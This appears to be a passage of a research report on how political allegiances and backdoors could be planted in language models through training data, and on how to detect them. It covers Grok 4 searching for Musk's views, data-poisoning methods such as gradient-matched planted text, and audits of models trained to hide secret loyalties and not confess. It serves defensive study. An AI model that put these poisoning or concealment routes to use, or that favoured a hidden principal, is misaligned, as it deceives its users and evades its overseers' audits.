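### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk proposed a much more ambitious kind of curation on 20 June 2025. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he wanted xAI's next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, because Musk thought models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

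Developers who rewrite web pages in cleaner prose try to keep the meaning. Under Musk's plan, the model would decide which claims were true, and its mistakes could all share the same bias. If it rewrote the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 corpus and introduced an error into one in 1,000, it would add errors to 3.15 million documents. If one in 1,000 of those errors supported the same false claim, about 3,150 documents would repeat it. That is within the range of document counts that usually implanted a false belief in the *Believe It or Not* experiments, although those experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so the comparison is rough. The rewriting model might also "correct" the pages that contradicted the claim, which no outsider could do.

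There is no public sign that xAI has made such a corpus or trained a model on it. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has kept releasing models, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 5 was due in early 2026 but hadn't appeared by 7 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). Musk said in August that Grok 5's training would include all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, which is a different plan from rewriting other people's text.

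Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, is the closest thing to the proposal that the public can see. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) criticizes its errors but thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find obscure details. Adair could check Grokipedia's articles about himself, but nobody outside the company could check a private training corpus that way.

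### When Grok looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering political questions. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Grok also searched for his views when asked about abortion and American immigration policy.

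Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in that conflict. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that it had no personal opinions, and that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". It searched the web for his position and X for his posts, then answered "Israel".

The behaviour wasn't consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that most answers didn't cite Musk. In one about New York's mayoral election, however, Grok warned that a candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision".

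Willison also read Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The prompt didn't mention Musk, and it required sources representing all sides for controversial questions that needed a search. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for one because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second change, which Willison (2025) also recorded, discouraged Grok from searching for information about its own identity and preferences. xAI later said the behaviour had stopped, according to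 The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

If this explanation is right, Grok's behavior didn't require anyone to plant an allegiance. The system prompt identified xAI as Grok's maker, the model would have learned from ordinary training text that Musk owned xAI, and it found his opinions by searching. On some questions, the result was the same as an allegiance to Musk would have produced. But Grok didn't hide what it was doing, and these tests don't show that it would have acted for Musk in other ways.

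xAI's explanation could be wrong or incomplete. Musk had often complained about political bias in chatbots, and post-training could have rewarded agreement with him without leaving any trace in the system prompt. The difference between "you" and "one" fits xAI's account better, since only "you" asks for the model's own opinion. Without the post-training data, though, outsiders can't rule out a deliberate cause.

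The fix that xAI described changed Grok's instructions but left its weights unchanged. The weights still encoded who owned xAI, so a copy running without the new instructions might have gone back to searching for the owner's views. A model built by a Kestrian state laboratory might look up the president's speeches for the same reason.

### Open, secret and unauthorised curation

Suppose a developer's corpus contains no newspapers from the country downstream of the Kestrian dam. There are several ways this could have happened:

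| What happened | Who knows |
|---|---|
| The company removed the newspapers and announced it | Anyone who reads the announcement |
| Managers had them removed but described the corpus as a neutral sample of the web | The managers and some staff |
| An engineer removed them without permission | The engineer |

The trained model could be identical in each case, so no test of the model alone would show which had occurred. The difference still affects which responses might work. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that regulation, market pressure and public criticism may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret loyalties are designed to escape all three and so need technical defences.

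Anyone can read China's standard, but Colville and colleagues point out that companies don't publish their safety assessments or lists of sensitive keywords. The licences of Chinese open models also let a company build a product on one without naming the model, so the product's users wouldn't know that China's rules had affected its answers.

Curation is unavoidable. Even the public Olmo 3 corpus is a small selection of the web. Keeping everything would also have been a choice, and would have favoured the governments that publish most. If a developer discloses its selection, people can at least argue, for example, that TildeOpen's definition of propaganda is too broad or that China's rule on the national image excludes legitimate criticism.

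A declared selection can still be unfair, and some declarations are too vague to judge. China's standard, for example, requires companies to combine foreign and domestic text "reasonably", which could mean almost any proportion.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders would need to know:

- which sources the company removed, and by what rule
- how many times it repeated each of the others
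- which model rewrote any of the text, and with what instructions
- which text it used in each stage of training, especially the last
- who approved each of these decisions

The list of domains that the EU requires would show very little of this. China's draft standard for pretraining data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would go further. Companies would have to attach a web address or other source to every document, record whether it contained risky content, and keep logs for tracing important operations. Those records could be very useful to an independent auditor, but the draft provides for inspections rather than publication. Waight and colleagues also want AI companies to be more open, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026).

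Suppose a company declares that 1% of its corpus comes from Kestrian government sites, but an auditor with access to the corpus finds 4%. If the log records a senior manager's approval of the extra text, the company has been curating secretly. If it records no approval, an insider may have acted without authority. If the auditor instead finds 1%, the declaration was accurate on that point, and critics can argue about whether 1% is too much.

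The auditor has to count the text because a dishonest company could publish a false declaration. The people who prepare the data also have to be unable to edit the log, or an insider could add the missing approval afterwards.

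## What can be checked in the training text and in the finished model

Developers can look for planted text or its effects at every stage from the web crawl to the finished product, but researchers have tested few of the methods for doing so on text planted in pretraining. An auditor who can read a company's corpus and logs still has to recognise the planted text, and a customer usually has only the finished model to examine.

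### Records, comments and blocked sites

Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record of all training data mainly because it would stop an attacker from adding untracked files. A company could filter the recorded data before training, or keep it for auditors to search afterwards. Forethought also suggests extra caution with data that a company generates midway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to tailor innocent-looking text to that model.

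Such a record could expose an engineer who added a thousand articles about Kestria by hand. It would be much less useful for detecting articles that a crawler collected from a Kestrian news site, because their listed source would be correct.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes but does not test three defences against planted comments. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the article above them. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Or they could compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as risky.

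Filtering comments separately from the rest of the page looks the most practical. Current filters score whole pages, so a planted comment usually gets through if the rest of the page does. WordPress accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its comment sections would cover most of those pages. Removing every comment would be simpler but would discard much of ordinary people's writing. Giving less weight to whole pages would penalise small sites for their comment settings, however good their articles were.

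Comparing crawls would cause many false alarms, because new comments appear in any live discussion. The method might suit Wikipedia better, because if someone times an edit for a snapshot and editors soon reverse it, the edit will appear in that snapshot but not in the ones before and after.

Blocking known propaganda sites takes little effort, and the TildeOpen team has done it. But it misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state text.

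Blocking outlets can also seriously damage the training data for a small language. About a tenth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 come from outlets labelled as controlled, but that label covers American-funded Radio Free Asia as well as Chinese state media. A developer who blocked every outlet with that label could remove some of Beijing's critics along with its supporters. Judging each outlet separately would avoid this, but the developer would need people who read Uyghur.

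### Tracing an answer back to documents

When a chatbot praises the dam, a developer can search the training corpus for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an Olmo model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool looks up phrases in a sorted index of the corpus, built in advance, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows as many as ten documents for each.

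OLMoTrace would catch a model repeating a Kestrian slogan, but not one arguing for Kestria in new words. The OLMoTrace paper also warns that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Unlike DFRLab's text-completion test, OLMoTrace requires the full training data, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Influence functions are an attempt to measure cause. They estimate how the loss on an answer q would change if a developer removed document z and trained the model again:

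influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how the loss on a piece of text changes as each weight changes. H describes how those gradients change with the weights. A large positive result means that training on the document probably made the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

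Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the texts with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They compared the two models to check that those texts had taught the property. The texts that the approximations ranked as most influential were relevant on average but didn't always have the property.

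Earlier results that Sindlinger and colleagues review are also discouraging. In one experiment with larger models, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another, keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that stated a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

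A slant is especially hard to trace from one answer, because a favourable answer about the dam resembles any other text about dams. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) instead traces training data from a concept represented inside the model. Simple versions of the method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions and ran more than ten times as fast. A developer might use the method to search for text that strengthened a general tendency to favour Kestria. But the tests used fine-tuning and post-training data, which are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

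### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Developers can try to weaken any backdoor by continuing to train on clean text, but Souly and colleagues found that this works slowly in pretraining. Huang and colleagues had more success by training in a second backdoor and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why this can work.

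Researchers measured how each trigger changed a model's internal activity, averaged over 50 prompts, and compared different backdoors that all made the model answer harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means two triggers changed the activity in exactly the same direction, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. If backdoors with the same purpose rely on the same internal mechanisms, training that disables one may disable another.

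Iwahana and colleagues used 200 examples to install a dummy backdoor and 200 more to remove it. This substantially weakened the unknown backdoor in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with little loss of general usefulness.

The method requires the defender to know what the backdoor is for, but not what triggers it. A developer worried about allegiances would have to guess this, and a dummy loyalty to one country might share little with a hidden loyalty to another. The experiment used backdoors planted in fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the method works on those planted in pretraining.

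### Harmless backdoors as a measurement

A developer could plant harmless backdoors to measure how much planted text gets through its own pipeline. Documents added to the raw crawl might teach a model to answer a meaningless phrase with the name of a flower, in batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents, each with its own phrase and flower. The developer could then count the documents that survived filtering and try the phrases after each stage of training to see which responses the model learned and kept. A triggered response may last longer than a general preference, so the developer could also study slant by adding articles that praise one invented product over another.

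This would cost little compared with training the model, and it would replace guesses based on small experiments with measurements of a real product. The responses would have to be harmless enough that nobody could misuse them if the phrases leaked.

No laboratory appears to have reported doing this in a model it released. The closest case is the 250-document study, in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted low-stakes backdoors in experimental models. Those models didn't go through a company's full filtering and post-training, the steps a developer would most want to test.

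### Comparing models from the inside

Ordinary performance tests don't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Comparing the internal activity of two models can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran the same text through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, then trained software to break both models' activity into 131,072 features, or recurring patterns. Some features were reserved for one model or the other. Qwen's included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the party-alignment feature changed how much Qwen censored its answers and followed the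 party's account.

The researchers hadn't told the software to look for politics, so this is strong evidence that the method can find a slant. The method is also prone to false alarms. In a test with artificial data, reserving features for each model helped it find more of the real differences, but usually more false ones too. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, though someone still has to sort through thousands of candidates.

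The method also doesn't show where a feature came from. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would help, since a slant that appears only in the assistant probably came from post-training. But an allegiance planted in pretraining could be present in both, in which case the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Models from two companies could also share it if both were trained on the same planted pages. The ideal comparison would be with a base model trained without the suspect text, but training one is expensive and requires knowing which text to suspect.

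### Changing the country in the question

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to Kestria can ask it the same questions about other countries and in other languages. The removed-or-hidden test uses similar comparisons to study slant, but an auditor checking for loyalty also needs tasks in which honest help would hurt the principal.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows why controls are necessary. When auditors already knew what to look for, one set of tests brought out loyal behaviour towards the true principal 18% of the time and towards four substitute principals 4–8% of the time. In another set, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. An auditor who tested only the suspect model and the suspected principal could easily conclude that a clean model had a secret loyalty.

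The controls require many conversations. Testing 50 possible principals in 40 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations in one language. Lamerton and Roger recommend starting with the most plausible principals.

An outsider's planted text might produce a loyalty that is easier to find, because someone who only publishes articles praising Kestria may have no practical way to teach a model to be loyal only to Kestria. When Lamerton and Roger left out training examples that showed the model refusing to help other politicians, the model also favoured some of those politicians, mainly ones similar to the principal.

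### Audits with and without the training data

Tests that don't look inside the model have missed narrow loyalties. Auditors do better against some other planted behaviours, especially with good tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on conversations demonstrating the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess.

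An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many openings, which the model continued as plain text rather than as chat. With this tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents.

That is encouraging, because planted web text would also consist mostly of documents. But these models were trained on the documents after pretraining, in concentrated form, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely. The success rates also don't measure false accusations, since every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour.

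Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easier document-trained models, but on average they did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool altered the model's activity to make it more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed those false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

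None of the tools in the benchmark gave the investigator the training data, but Lamerton and Roger tested what access to it could add. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The last column gives the expected number of planted conversations in a sample of 100.

| Planted share of the data | Rated 5 | Planted, among those rated 5 | Expected in the sample |
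|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.1 |

The monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations, but even one correct flag could start an investigation. Checking the data therefore revealed a loyalty that questioning the model rarely did.

The same check would work much less well on a pretraining corpus. If 250 planted documents were scattered among the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 corpus, a random sample of 100 would include one of them about once in 126,000 tries. In each sample in the table, the monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations, or about 2% of the innocent ones. If it read the whole Olmo 3 corpus and made mistakes at that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 60 million documents.

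No company could have people review that many flagged documents. Deleting them all might remove exile newspapers, minority political writing and foreign journalism, which a monitor searching for political influence can flag as suspicious. Planted articles could also be harder to spot than Lamerton and Roger's examples, which encouraged extreme acts such as political violence.

### Why a clean corpus can still be dangerous

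A model can learn a behaviour that never appears in its training text, so searching the corpus for that behaviour can miss it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a method that was meant to let the owner of a dataset find out whether a company had trained on it.

They made up a secret prompt and response out of random tokens and calculated how training on that pair would change a model's weights. They then searched for different text that would push the weights in nearly the same direction:

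maximise cos(gradient of the secret pair, gradient of the planted text)

A cosine of 1 would mean the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction. The researchers scattered the resulting text through the training data and trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the secret pair itself was not in the corpus.

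To check whether a model had learned the response, they looked for its tokens among the model's most likely continuations of the secret prompt. An unpoisoned model would rank a given random token in its top 20 with a probability of

20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.04%

because the vocabulary had 49,136 tokens. The largest model predicted so many of the secret tokens that the probability of a chance result was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Its benchmark scores were about the same as a clean model's.

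An auditor who searched that corpus for the secret prompt followed by its response would find nothing, and neither would OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches. The corpus did contain clues, though. A sample of planted text printed in the paper is mostly nonsense and includes several words from the end of the secret sequence. A standard quality classifier rated all the planted text as low quality, so an ordinary filter could have removed it even if no one knew what it taught.

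The experiment therefore shows that a response's absence from the corpus doesn't prove the model is safe. It doesn't show that an outsider could use this method to create an allegiance, because Bouaziz and colleagues taught short random responses, needed a similar model to design the text, and didn't test whether the effect survived post-training. Readable text may be harder to filter out, such as the harmless answers that gave Betley and colleagues' model a dictator's persona.
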